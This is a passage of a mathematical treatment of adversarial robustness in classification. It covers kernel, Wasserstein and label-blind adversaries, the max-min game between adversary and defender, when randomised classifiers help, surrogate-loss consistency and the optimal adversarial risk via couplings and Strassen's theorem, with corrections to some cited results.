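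At smaller values of λ, separate gradient searches can waste distance, as the previous section described. In one example with λ = 3, the searches move (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). Swapping the two destinations lowers the total squared distance from about 36.6 to 28.0. If the limit applied to each input separately, the swap would gain nothing, because unused distance would have no value.

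Training against a penalised adversary can still protect against an adversary with a pointwise budget. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 per image. The classifier trained against their convex-network maps correctly classified 57.7% of the attacked images. Accuracy was 48.9% after training with separate penalised searches and 50.3% after training with a pointwise budget.

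### The p-Wasserstein adversary

An average budget can also limit how far a whole distribution moves. The p-Wasserstein distance is

W_p(α, β) = ( inf_π E_{(x, x′)∼π}[ d(x, x′)^p ] )^{1/p},

where the infimum is over all couplings of α and β. A p-Wasserstein adversary with budget ε may replace each class distribution ρ_y by any distribution within W_p distance ε of it. Let R_p(h) be the highest risk it can cause. Pydi and Jog show that

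R_kernel(h) ≤ R_p(h) for every classifier h and every p ≥ 1.

A kernel that moves no input further than ε also keeps the average of d(x, x′)^p at or below ε^p, so the p-Wasserstein adversary can do everything the kernel adversary can. A guarantee against the p-Wasserstein adversary therefore holds against the kernel adversary with the same ε. The converse fails, for example, when all the data lie at 0, errors occur at x′ ≥ 1 and ε = 0.3. The kernel adversary then causes no errors, but the p-Wasserstein adversary can move a share 0.3^p of the mass to 1. The resulting risk is 0.3 for p = 1 and 0.09 for p = 2, and tends to 0 as p grows.

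The inequality can also be strict when the classifier is chosen to be as robust as possible. Let class 0 be uniform on [0, 1], with all of class 1 at 0, equally likely labels and ε = 1/4. The classifier assigns label 1 to every point up to 1/4 and label 0 to every point above it. The kernel adversary cannot move class 1 past 1/4, so it causes no errors there. It can move a class-0 input to 1/4 or below only if the input starts at 1/2 or below, which is true of half the class, so the risk is 1/4.

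No classifier can have a risk below 1/4 against the kernel adversary. The adversary can move all of class 1 and the lower half of class 0 to the point 1/4. That point then holds half of all the data with label 1 and a quarter with label 0, so predicting either label there is wrong on at least a quarter of the data.

The 1-Wasserstein adversary can make the two classes identical by halving every class-0 input and spreading class 1 uniformly over [0, 1/2]. Each change moves its class by 1/4 on average. Both classes are then uniform on [0, 1/2], so every classifier has a risk of 1/2. Against the classifier with its threshold at 1/4, the adversary can raise the risk to close to 0.98 by moving almost all of class 1 just past the threshold and leaving about 96% of class 0 at or below it.

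With the same two classes, the p-Wasserstein adversary can force a strictly higher risk than the kernel adversary for every finite p. Moving each class-0 input x to x/2 takes a W_p budget of ε = ½(p + 1)^(−1/p), and so does spreading class 1 uniformly over [0, 1/2]. Both classes then have the same distribution, so the p-Wasserstein adversary forces a risk of 1/2 on every classifier. A classifier with its threshold at ε limits the kernel adversary to a risk of ε, which is about 0.29 for p = 2 and below 1/2 for every finite p.

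Pydi and Jog's 2019 preprint uses these classes with ε = 3/4 and gives 3/8 as the lowest risk against the kernel adversary. This contradicts its own Theorem 3, under which no classifier can do better than chance if W∞ between the classes is at most 2ε. Here W∞ = 1 and 2ε = 1.5, so the correct value is 1/2. The adversary can achieve it by moving every input in both classes to 1/2, which is at most 1/2 away. The value 3/8 includes only the class-0 inputs that already lie below the threshold of 3/4 and omits those the adversary can move there. The version published in 2021 has the same mistake. The inequality itself is correct, and the example works with ε = 1/4.

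Some budgets on distributions do not describe an adversary that moves inputs. A limit on Kullback–Leibler divergence, for instance, allows an adversary only to change the probabilities of points already in the data. If all the data is at 0, such an adversary can do nothing. Gao and Kleywegt compare the brightness histograms of photographs. By Kullback–Leibler divergence, a low-contrast photograph is closer to a version too dark to show much detail (2.33) than to the original with full contrast (5.05). The 1-Wasserstein distance reverses the order, with 84.0 for the dark version and 30.7 for the original, because it accounts for how far apart two shades of grey are.

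### An adversary that cannot see the label

A label-blind adversary must use the same kernel for every label. It sees x and may know how likely each label is at x, but it chooses x′ before it learns y. Writing P(y | x) for the probability of label y at x, its highest risk is

R_blind(h) = E_x[ sup_{d(x, x′) ≤ ε} Σ_y P(y | x) · loss(x′, y) ].

For the label-aware adversary of the earlier sections, the supremum is inside the sum:

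R_sup(h) = E_x[ Σ_y P(y | x) · sup_{d(x, x′) ≤ ε} loss(x′, y) ].

The highest value of an average cannot exceed the average of the highest values, so R_blind ≤ R_sup. The two risks are equal if x determines the label.

Suppose all the data is at x = 0, where label 1 has probability 0.6 and label 0 has probability 0.4. The classifier predicts 1 when x′ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 1.

- **No attack.** The classifier predicts 1 and is wrong with probability 0.4.
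- **Label-blind attack.** The adversary moves every input below 0. The classifier predicts 0 and is wrong with probability 0.6.
- **Label-aware attack.** The adversary moves inputs with label 1 below 0 and leaves those with label 0 in place. The classifier is always wrong.

Randomisation does not help the label-blind adversary. If it moves the input below 0 with probability q, the risk is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1. The mixture argument for maps and kernels still applies, because the budget limits every move and every map in the mixture ignores the label.

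With two labels and the 0-1 loss, R_sup − R_blind is the average of min(P(0 | x), P(1 | x)) over the data, with inputs from which the adversary can reach only one prediction counted as zero. At those inputs, knowing the label makes no difference. Where the adversary can reach both predictions, a label-aware attack always succeeds, but the best label-blind attack fails whenever the less likely label occurs. The difference between the two risks is never more than the lowest ordinary risk of any classifier.

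In the threshold example from the first section, a label-aware adversary with a budget of 0.5 doubles the risk from 0.25 to 0.5, but a label-blind adversary with the same budget cannot raise it. The label-blind adversary can move only inputs between 1 and 2 across the threshold. Both labels are equally likely for those inputs, so any prediction is wrong half the time.

Which adversary is appropriate depends on the application. The sender of a spam message knows that it is spam, but someone who tampers with the inputs to a forecast may not know what will happen. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, study the second situation. The response is Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the true regression function and ξ is noise with mean zero given X. An estimator g predicts Y, and the adversary may replace X by any X′ in a set A(X). Their risk for squared error is

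E[ sup_{X′ ∈ A(X)} |g(X′) − f(X)|² ] = E[ sup_{X′ ∈ A(X)} E[ |g(X′) − Y|² | X ] ] − E|ξ|².

The inner expectation averages over Y before the adversary chooses X′, as in R_blind. To find the worst X′, the adversary must know both g and f, or at least have a good estimate of f.

Peng and Yang bound the advantage of seeing Y. For absolute error, the triangle inequality gives

E[ sup_{X′ ∈ A(X)} |g(X′) − Y| ] ≤ E[ sup_{X′ ∈ A(X)} |g(X′) − f(X)| ] + E|ξ|.

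The noise term plays the same role as the overlap between classes. The two sides can be equal. Suppose X = 0, Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, g(x) = x, and the adversary may move X by up to 1. An adversary that sees Y chooses X′ = −Y and causes an error of 2. On the right-hand side, f(0) = 0, so the first term and the noise term are both 1, and their sum is 2.

The risk without access to Y also determines how large an attack must be to affect learning. Let n be the sample size, m the number of input coordinates, r the largest perturbation and β the smoothness of f. For errors raised to the power s, Peng and Yang show that the lowest risk an estimator can guarantee over all such f is of order

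n^(−sβ/(2β + m)) + r^(s · min(1, β)).

The first term is the usual error from estimating f with a finite sample, and the second comes from the attack. With squared error, one input coordinate and β = 1, the sum is n^(−2/3) + r². Up to a constant factor, the attack term is larger once r exceeds n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for a sample of 1,000.

Peng and Yang also describe an adversary that shifts the distribution of X and draws a new response at the shifted input. They state that, for a suitable set of shifts, this adversary causes at least as much loss as one that sees Y, but this is not true in general. If label 1 has probability 0.6 at every input, no shift can raise a classifier's error rate above 0.6, whereas an adversary that sees the label can raise it to 1 if it can move any input to a point with either prediction. The distributional adversary of Pydi and Jog, whom they cite for the claim,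 avoids this problem because it shifts each class separately and keeps the original labels.

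## Deciding who moves first: randomisation in the game between adversary and classifier

Randomisation gives the adversary no advantage against a classifier it already knows. But if the adversary must commit to its attack before the classifier is chosen, a random attack may cause far more errors than any deterministic map.

### The order of play

The adversary plays a zero-sum game against a defender. The defender picks a classifier h from some set, and the adversary picks a kernel family κ within budget. The adversary tries to maximise the resulting expected loss r(h, κ), while the defender tries to minimise it.

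If the defender moves first, the adversary responds to h with the worst κ, and the result is inf_h sup_κ r(h, κ), the optimal adversarial risk. If the adversary moves first, the defender responds to κ with the best h, and the result is sup_κ inf_h r(h, κ). For any particular h and κ,

inf_{h′} r(h′, κ) ≤ r(h, κ) ≤ sup_{κ′} r(h, κ′).

The left side does not depend on h and the right side does not depend on κ, so

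sup_κ inf_h r(h, κ) ≤ inf_h sup_κ r(h, κ).

This is the max-min inequality. Moving second is never a disadvantage, and if the two sides are equal, it is no advantage either.

Restricting the adversary to maps leaves the right side unchanged, because R_map = R_kernel for every h, but it can change the left side. The earlier proof that no mixture of maps beats the best map relied on the risk of a fixed classifier being linear in κ. When the adversary moves first, the error it can guarantee is inf_h r(h, κ), which is concave in κ because it is an infimum of linear functions. A mixture of two maps therefore guarantees at least the average of what the two maps guarantee, and sometimes more.

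### An adversary that commits first

Suppose class 0 has mass 1/2 at 0 and class 1 has mass 1/4 at each of −2 and 2. The adversary can move each point by at most 1, and the defender may use any classifier. Points from the two classes can then be moved to the same position only at −1 and 1.

A map must send all of class 0 to one point. If it sends class 0 to −1 and the class-1 inputs to −1 and 1, the defender labels −1 as class 0 and 1 as class 1. The only errors are the class-1 inputs at −1, so the risk is 1/4. No map can force a higher risk, because it can make class 0 overlap with only one half of class 1.

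A kernel can send half of class 0 to −1 and half to 1. Each of these points then holds mass 1/4 from each class, so every classifier mislabels mass 1/4 at each point and has risk 1/2. The defender can't get below 1/2 by moving first, but can reach it by predicting class 0 everywhere.

| Who moves first | Adversary uses maps | Adversary uses kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Defender | 1/2 | 1/2 |

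The kernel is an even mixture of two maps that each force a risk of only 1/4. The mixture forces a higher risk only if the defender can't tell which map the adversary drew. A defender who knew that the adversary had moved class 0 to −1 could bring the risk back to 1/4.

Spreading class 0 evenly over [−0.001, 0.001] removes the randomised adversary's advantage, since a map can send the left half to −1 and the right half to 1. But the advantage can also occur without atoms. Put the same example in the plane and stretch each point into a vertical segment of length 1, so that class 0 is uniform on the segment above (0, 0) and class 1 on the segments above (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A class-0 input at height t can meet class 1 only at (−1, t) or (1, t). A map can send it to only one of these points, where class 0 then has twice the density of class 1. The defender can therefore again limit the risk to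 1/4, while a kernel that splits every point evenly between the two sides forces a risk of 1/2.

### Two classifiers and a hidden draw

The defender can also gain by being unpredictable. In the earlier example from Meunier and colleagues, half the data is at 0 with label −1, a quarter is at each of −1 and 1 with label +1, and the budget is 1. Suppose the defender has only two classifiers. The left classifier assigns +1 only to points below −1/2, and the right one only to points above 1/2. Each has an ordinary risk of 1/4.

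The adversary should move all the +1 inputs to 0, where both classifiers output −1. It must then decide where to send the inputs that started at 0. The table gives the risk in each case.

| Defender | 0 goes to −1 | 0 goes to 1 | 0 is split evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left classifier | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Right classifier | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Even mixture | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1. Choosing one of the two at random for each input, with equal probability, lowers the risk to 3/4, because no destination for the inputs at 0 fools both classifiers. If the adversary commits first, a deterministic map achieves a risk of 1/2, because the defender can choose the classifier that the map doesn't fool at 0. Splitting the inputs at 0 evenly between two destinations raises the risk to 3/4.

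The figure of 3/4 for the mixture assumes that the adversary knows the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. An adversary that sees the draw can attack the chosen classifier and cause a risk of 1. *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers* (2024) calls an adversary "oblivious" if it knows the whole algorithm, including the distribution of its random seed, but not the seed itself. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same assumption. Its attacker has access to the architecture and gradients and can make unlimited queries, but neither knows nor controls the randomness behind a prediction.

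The difference between the two attackers has a simple formula. Let the defender draw classifier h_i with probability q_i. For a labelled input (x, y), the attacker who sees the draw succeeds with probability equal to the total weight of the classifiers that some reachable point fools. The attacker who doesn't see it must choose one x′, and succeeds with probability equal to the weight of the classifiers that x′ fools. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the difference the matching penny gap, after the game in which one player wins by matching the other's coin. Averaging over the data gives

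risk of the mixture = Σ_i q_i R_sup(h_i) − expected gap.

In the example, the gap is 1/2 at the inputs with label −1 and zero elsewhere, so the expected gap is 1/4 and the risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. A mixture beats the best classifier in the set exactly when its expected gap exceeds the difference between the average risk of its members and the lowest risk in the set.

An attacker with several attempts is even stronger. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues mention work in which the attacker needs only one success in N independent attempts. In the example, the risk against this attacker is 1 − 2^(−(N+1)), which is 0.75 for one attempt and about 0.98 for five. If the defender draws one classifier and then keeps it, the attacker needs only two attempts, one at −1 and one at 1.

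### Minimax theorems

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. If one exists, the two sides of the max-min inequality are equal. The equilibrium is mixed if the defender draws a classifier at random, and pure if the defender uses a single one.

Meunier and colleagues prove that the order of play does not matter when both players may randomise. Their theorem keeps the conditions of their earlier result on worst attacks: closed balls are compact, and the loss is upper semi-continuous in the input and lies between 0 and some constant M. It also requires the classifiers to have parameters θ in a complete separable metric space. Then

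inf_μ max_κ E_{θ∼μ}[r(θ, κ)] = max_κ inf_μ E_{θ∼μ}[r(θ, κ)],

where μ ranges over distributions on the parameters. Some attack always attains the maximum on the right. The defender has a best mixture if the parameter space is compact and the loss is lower semi-continuous in θ. The 0-1 loss usually fails this last condition, because it jumps up when a score reaches zero. The theorem then gives only approximate equilibria, in which the defender comes within any chosen δ > 0 of the value. With finitely many classifiers an exact equilibrium always exists.

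The proof applies a minimax theorem by Fan, which requires the first player's choices to form a compact convex set and the second player's to form a convex set. The payoff must be concave and upper semi-continuous in the first player's choice and convex in the second's. As explained earlier, the distributions that a kernel adversary can produce form a compact convex set. Distributions over classifiers form a convex set, and the expected loss is linear in each player's choice. The proof relies on both kinds of randomisation because deterministic maps and single classifiers do not usually form convex sets.

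The same argument works for single classifiers if their parameters form a convex set and the loss is convex in those parameters. Meunier and colleagues call this result limited because other researchers have shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the 0-1 loss under attack.

### Two labels and no limit on the classifier

With two labels, the defender can do without randomisation if every decision region is available. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that for any randomised classifier there is a deterministic one whose adversarial risk is no higher, and that it can be found by thresholding. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier gives x the label 1, and let h_t assign label 1 exactly where p(x) > t. A short calculation shows why some threshold t works:

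1. For an input of class 0, the worst-case loss is the highest value of p within reach. This equals the length of the set of thresholds t in [0, 1] for which some reachable x′ has p(x′) > t. These are exactly the thresholds at which the adversary can fool h_t.
2. For an input of class 1, the worst-case loss is the highest value of 1 − p within reach. In the same way, it equals the length of the set of thresholds at which the adversary can fool h_t.
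3. Averaging over the data, the risk of the randomised classifier is the average of R_sup(h_t) over t from 0 to 1. At least one h_t has a risk no higher than this average.

In the two-classifier example, the even mixture predicts +1 with probability 1/2 outside [−1/2, 1/2] and never inside it. Thresholding this probability at a value below 1/2 gives a classifier with risk 1, while a threshold of 1/2 or more gives the classifier that always predicts −1, with risk 1/2. The average of the two risks is 3/4, which is the mixture's risk, so the constant classifier does better. The mixture was useful only because the defender could not choose the constant classifier.

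Thresholds also lead to a minimax theorem for deterministic classifiers. Suppose closed balls are compact, and let the defender choose any continuous function p with values in [0, 1]. These functions form a convex set and the risk is linear in p, so Fan's theorem applies. Continuous functions come arbitrarily close to the best Borel classifier against a fixed attack, and for any p, some threshold does at least as well as p. The risk over all Borel classifiers is therefore the same whichever side moves first, and the adversary has an optimal attack when it moves first.

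Pydi and Jog proved the equality by other methods and partly in different spaces. They regard Fan's theorem as inapplicable because arbitrary decision regions don't form a convex set. This is true until continuous functions and thresholds are added.

| Space | Are the two orders equal? | What the theorem says about optimal choices |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Yes | An optimal attack and an optimal decision region both exist |
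| Complete, separable, with midpoints; equal label probabilities | Yes | An optimal attack exists |
| Complete, separable, with midpoints; any label probabilities | Yes | Only approximate equilibria |

A space has midpoints if, for any two points, there is a third at half their distance from each. Every normed space has midpoints, but a space in which all distinct points are at distance 1 does not. Pydi and Jog need midpoints for a transport formula that gives the value of the game. The argument with thresholds needs compact balls instead of midpoints, and infinite-dimensional normed spaces don't have compact balls.

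Their Euclidean theorem allows all Lebesgue-measurable decision regions, but an earlier section showed that the distributional risk may be undefined for such regions. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* avoids this problem by giving a version with Borel regions, in which both optimal choices still exist.

Pydi and Jog call their equilibrium pure, but the adversary in it chooses perturbed distributions and may need to split points to produce them. In the example with class 1 at −2 and 2, one such equilibrium has the classifier predict class 0 everywhere and the adversary split class 0 evenly. If the adversary may use only maps, no equilibrium exists in this example, because the two orders of play give different risks, 1/4 and 1/2.

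### Why a penalty removes the equilibrium

Pinot and colleagues had proved in 2020 that the game has no pure equilibrium, which appears to contradict Pydi and Jog. In their game the adversary maximises

r(h, f) − λ · Ω(f), with 0 < λ < 1,

where f is a family of maps and Ω is either the share of inputs it moves or the average distance it moves them. Pydi and Jog describe this penalty as replacing the pointwise budget, but Pinot and colleagues keep the budget and add the penalty to it.

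In the threshold example, the classes are uniform on [0, 2] and [1, 3], the threshold is 1.5, and we take a budget of 0.25. Without a penalty, the adversary can shift all of class 0 right by 0.25 and all of class 1 left by 0.25. The classes are then equally dense on [0.75, 2.25], where any labelling is equally good, so the threshold at 1.5 is still a best response. The shift is also a worst-case attack on that threshold, so the two form a pure equilibrium with a risk of 0.375.

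Most of these moves cause no errors and only keep the two classes balanced around the boundary. If the adversary incurs a penalty of λ per unit of mass it moves, it moves only the inputs it can turn into errors, which are class 0 on [1.25, 1.5) and class 1 on [1.5, 1.75). No class-0 inputs remain on [1.25, 1.5), so the defender should now predict 1 there, and should predict 0 on [1.5, 1.75) for the same reason. If the adversary moved each attacked input by 0.25, relabelling the two intervals cuts the error on the attacked data from 0.375 to 0.125. The adversary then has a reason to change its attack, which gives the defender a reason to change the classifier again.

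Letting this adversary randomise would not restore the equilibrium. The adversary gains 1 − λ > 0 from each input it can turn into an error, so any best response moves all such inputs. The two theorems differ in the penalty for unnecessary moves.

Pinot and colleagues show that a mixture beats any deterministic classifier in the penalised game. They take a classifier h_1 and find h_2, the best response to the adversary's best attack on h_1. The mixture uses h_1 with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ, and h_2 otherwise. An attack that fools only h_2 gains at most 1 − α, which is less than the penalty λ, and an attack on h_1 works only part of the time.

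In the threshold example with λ = 0.5, the threshold at 1.5 has a penalised risk of 0.375 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.3125. Mixing it with the relabelled classifier at α = 0.75 lowers the penalised risk to 0.25. No classifier can do better, because 0.25 is the lowest ordinary risk and the adversary can always leave the data unchanged.

Both theorems require the defender to have some reason to use both labels, but their statements omit this condition. Suppose the two classes have the same distribution but 90% of inputs have label −1. Predicting −1 everywhere is the best response to unattacked data, and no attack changes its error rate of 10%, so the penalised adversary should do nothing. These two strategies form a pure equilibrium, and no mixture improves on it.

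The penalty also affects attacks that transfer between classifiers. Pinot and colleagues conclude that an attack designed for an unknown classifier is always weaker than one designed for a known classifier. Without the penalty, this is false when there are two labels and the defender may use any classifier. In that case, if the adversary moves first and chooses an optimal attack, every classifier has at least the optimal adversarial risk under that attack, including classifiers the adversary has never seen.

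### When a randomised classifier helps

For two labels, the threshold argument shows that whether randomising helps depends on whether the defender's set contains the deterministic classifier h_t. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues derive h_t for two common defences. For a random choice among finitely many classifiers, it is a weighted vote with a suitable threshold. For a classifier that adds noise to its input, it is a slight generalisation of randomised smoothing, which predicts the label most likely under the noise. If the decision regions in the defender's set are closed under unions and intersections, the set contains every weighted vote of its members, so randomising over finitely many of them gains nothing. The decision regions of linear classifiers are not closed in this way. The left and right classifiers of the earlier example are linear, but the intersection of their +1 regions is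 empty and the union is two separate half-lines.

An experiment by Meunier and colleagues has the same structure in two dimensions. One class was normally distributed around the origin and the other around two points at distance 3 on either side. The best mixture of ten random linear classifiers had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single one once the adversary's budget exceeded 2.

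Finding the best mixture of L given classifiers is a convex problem in the L weights. Meunier and colleagues solve it by repeatedly attacking the current mixture and moving weight away from the classifiers that the attack hurts most. After T rounds with attacks accurate to within δ, the best mixture found is within 2δ + 2M√(L/T) of the optimum. With ten classifiers, exact attacks and M = 1, this bound is about 0.03 after 40,000 rounds. The attack takes the most computation, and computing it exactly is usually NP-hard. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) instead randomises both sides explicitly, with one distribution over classifiers and one over the ball around each data point, and adds a regularising term to the game.

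With three or more labels, randomisation can help even if the defender may use any classifier. Suppose three equally likely classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2, and the adversary's budget is 1. The adversary can move any two classes to the midpoint of the side between them, but it can't move all three to the same point.

- **Deterministic classifier, moving first.** To protect a class, the defender must give its label to both midpoints it can reach. Any two classes share a midpoint, so the defender can protect only one class, and the risk is 2/3.
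- **Randomised classifier, moving first.** At each midpoint the defender chooses between the two nearest classes with a fair coin. Every class is then wrong at most half the time, and the risk is 1/2.
- **Kernel adversary, moving first.** It sends half of each class to each midpoint within reach. Each midpoint holds two classes in equal amounts, which forces a risk of 1/2.
- **Map adversary, moving first.** It can bring only one pair of classes together, so it forces a risk of 1/3.

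*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies discrete data with many classes. It identifies three structural conditions on where the data lies and treats the defender's task as a set packing problem, in which one selects sets that do not overlap. In the triangle, for example, a deterministic defender selects inputs so that no two with different labels have overlapping reachable sets, while a randomised defender can select fractions of inputs.

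*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) presents a general procedure for making a robust randomised classifier deterministic while preserving the extent of its robustness. One motivation is that important decisions call for consistent labels. The triangle example shows that no such procedure can always preserve the expected 0-1 risk, since every deterministic classifier there has a risk of at least 2/3.

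Experiments with image classifiers use a restricted set of classifiers and many labels, so the theorems do not rule out a gain from randomisation. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Pinot and colleagues mixed an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on attacks against the first. Under an attack adapted to the mixture, with a budget of 0.031 per pixel, the mixture's accuracy was 55%, against 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. Accuracy without an attack fell from 83% to 80%. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks and reported a gain of just over one percentage point in robust accuracy, but training four networks took about twelve times as long. The larger gain may be overstated, because Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that randomised classifiers are difficult to attack efficiently, and a weak attack makes any defence look better.

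### Optimal attacks and surrogate losses

Training algorithms seldom minimise the 0-1 loss directly. They fit a score f, predict label 1 where f(x) > 0, and minimise a surrogate loss φ that is continuous, never increases and tends to 0 for large scores. The adversarial surrogate risk is

R_φ(f) = P(1) · E_{x∼ρ_1}[sup φ(f(x′))] + P(0) · E_{x∼ρ_0}[sup φ(−f(x′))],

where each supremum runs over x′ within ε of x. A low value is useful only if it implies a low adversarial error rate.

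This can fail for every convex φ. Suppose both classes are equally likely and uniform on the ball of radius ε around the origin. Let f_n be −1/n at the origin and 1/n everywhere else. The adversary can move any input to the origin or away from it, so f_n is always wrong, while a constant classifier is wrong half the time. Yet R_φ(f_n) = φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0), the lowest possible value of R_φ in this example when φ is convex. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows when such failures occur for data with a density. If φ is convex and works without an adversary, minimising R_φ also minimises the adversarial error rate exactly when the optimal classifier is unique, roughly in the sense that any two optimal decision regions differ only on points whose labels do not affect the risk.

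The game explains this condition. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, also by Frank, states that the optimal classifier is unique in this sense exactly when some optimal attack leaves zero probability on points where the two classes are equally likely. For two equally likely normal distributions with the same variance, an optimal attack shifts each mean towards the other by ε if the means are more than 2ε apart. If they are 2ε apart or less, the adversary can make the two distributions identical, and uniqueness fails.

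The surrogate game has its own minimax theorem. The lowest R_φ equals the highest value, over all perturbed distributions within W∞ distance ε, of the lowest ordinary surrogate risk, and both players have optimal choices if scores may be infinite. Any optimal attack in the surrogate game is also optimal in the 0-1 game. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* uses one such attack κ* to split the excess adversarial error of f, meaning its error above the optimum, into two non-negative parts:

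1. the amount by which κ* falls short of the worst attack on f;
2. the ordinary excess error of f on data that κ* has perturbed.

The excess surrogate risk splits in the same way, so the proof can compare the two point by point, as in ordinary classification. Suppose κ* moves an input to a point where f is correct, although f is wrong at another point within reach. If the score at the chosen point is far from zero on the correct side, the surrogate loss under κ* is well below the worst case. If the score is close to zero, f barely favours either label at a point where one may be clearly more likely, so the ordinary surrogate loss is too high.

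Let η*(x) be the probability of label 1 at x after the optimal attack, and suppose it is never closer to 1/2 than a constant α. Write C(η) for the lowest value of ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a) over all scores a. Provided that C(1/2 − α) < φ(0),

excess adversarial error ≤ 2.62 / (φ(0) − C(1/2 − α)) × excess surrogate risk,

where 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2 rounded up. For the hinge loss φ(a) = max(0, 1 − a), φ(0) is 1 and C(η) is 2 · min(η, 1 − η). With α = 1/4 the factor is about 5.2, so a score within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate risk has an adversarial error rate within about 0.052 of the optimum.

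The attacked data must satisfy the condition, and it can fail to do so even when the original data satisfies it. Both satisfy it if, for example, the inputs lie on two intervals at least 2ε apart and label 1 has probability 1/4 on one interval and 3/4 on the other. Leaving the data in place is then an optimal attack, and α = 1/4. For cases where η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 but equals it with probability zero, Frank proves a weaker bound that depends on how much of the attacked data has η* near 1/2. This bound still implies that the adversarial error approaches its optimum as the surrogate risk approaches its own, and it covers the normal distributions above when their means are more than 2ε apart.

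## Computing the lowest risk any classifier can reach

With two labels and no limit on the classifier, the optimal adversarial risk depends only on how much of one class lies near the other. For two equally likely classes,

R* = ½ [1 − D_ε(ρ_0, ρ_1)],

where R* is the optimal adversarial risk. To find D_ε, pair all the mass of class 0 with the mass of class 1, leaving as little as possible in pairs more than 2ε apart. D_ε is the mass that remains in those distant pairs:

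D_ε(ρ_0, ρ_1) = inf_π π( d(x_0, x_1) > 2ε ),

where π ranges over all couplings of the two class distributions. At ε = 0 this is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set, and R* is the lowest ordinary risk.

### Why close pairs force errors

The distance is 2ε because the adversary can move inputs from both classes. If x_0 from class 0 and x_1 from class 1 are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of each. A classifier gives the midpoint only one label, so the adversary can cause an error on at least one of the two inputs by moving it there.

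As before, let S_y(x) be the highest loss within reach of x for label y. Then S_0(x_0) + S_1(x_1) ≥ 1 for every close pair, and for any classifier h and any coupling π,

R_sup(h) = ½ E_π[S_0(x_0) + S_1(x_1)] ≥ ½ π( d(x_0, x_1) ≤ 2ε ).

The coupling with the most close pairs gives the strongest bound, which is ½[1 − D_ε].

Suppose each class has three equally likely inputs on a line, class 0 at 0, 3 and 9 and class 1 at 2, 4 and 12, and the budget is 1. The close pairs are 0 with 2, 3 with 2, and 3 with 4. Pairing 0 with 2 and 3 with 4 leaves only 9 and 12 in a distant pair, whereas pairing 3 with 2 would also leave 0 and 4 without close partners. So D_ε = 1/3, and no classifier has a risk below 1/3.

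### Strassen's theorem

To show that some classifier comes arbitrarily close to this bound, Pydi and Jog use Strassen's theorem, which describes D_ε without couplings:

D_ε(ρ_0, ρ_1) = sup_A { ρ_1(A) − ρ_0(A^{2ε}) }.

Here A ranges over closed sets, and A^{2ε} contains every point whose distance from A is at most 2ε. One direction of the theorem is simple, because class-1 mass in A can form close pairs only with class-0 mass in A^{2ε}, so any excess must go into distant pairs. The other direction is that some choice of A makes this excess equal to D_ε or arbitrarily close to it.

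Such a set A also gives a good classifier, which predicts 1 within ε of A and 0 elsewhere. The adversary cannot move a class-1 input in A out of the region labelled 1, and it can move a class-0 input into that region only from A^{2ε}. The risk is therefore at most ½[1 − ρ_1(A) + ρ_0(A^{2ε})], which is ½[1 − D_ε] for the best A. In the example, A = {12} works. The classifier predicts 1 on [11, 13] and is wrong only about the inputs at 2 and 4, so its risk is 2/6 = 1/3.

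Pydi and Jog first proved the formula for classifiers whose region labelled 1 is closed, then extended it to all Borel regions in 2022. The 2022 theorem is stated for every complete separable metric space, but the formula can fail in spaces without midpoints. For example, in a space with only two points, at distance 1, with one class at each and ε = 0.5, the adversary cannot move anything, so R* = 0. But the points are no more than 2ε apart, so D_ε = 0 and the formula gives 1/2. The error in the proof is treating two successive expansions by ε as one expansion by 2ε. This problem does not arise for bit strings when the budget is a whole number k, because any two strings that differ in at most 2k places have a third string within k of both.

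### The midpoint attack

An optimal pairing also gives the adversary a kernel for each class:

1. For an input x_0 of class 0, draw a partner x_1 from the coupling's conditional distribution given x_0.
2. If the partner is at most 2ε away, move x_0 to the midpoint. Otherwise leave it in place.
3. Treat class 1 in the same way, drawing partners from class 0.

No input moves further than ε. The midpoint must be a measurable function of the pair, which is obvious in Euclidean space because the midpoint is (x_0 + x_1)/2. For general spaces with midpoints, Pydi and Jog take this measurability from *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), which they also credit with a similar result on optimal attacks.

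After the attack, the two class distributions share a total mass of 1 − D_ε at the same midpoints. The total variation distance between them is therefore at most D_ε, and every classifier has a risk of at least ½[1 − D_ε] on the attacked data. This holds even if the defender chooses the classifier after learning the kernels, so the attack is optimal for an adversary that moves first. D_ε is therefore also the smallest total variation distance between any two distributions within W∞ distance ε of the two classes.

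In the example on the line, the attack moves 0 and 2 to 1, and 3 and 4 to 3.5. Each input has only one partner, so the kernels are deterministic maps. In the previous section's example, with class 0 at 0 and class 1 at −2 and 2, the input at 0 has two equally likely partners, so the midpoint attack is the kernel that splits the mass at 0 evenly between −1 and 1.

### An independent proof

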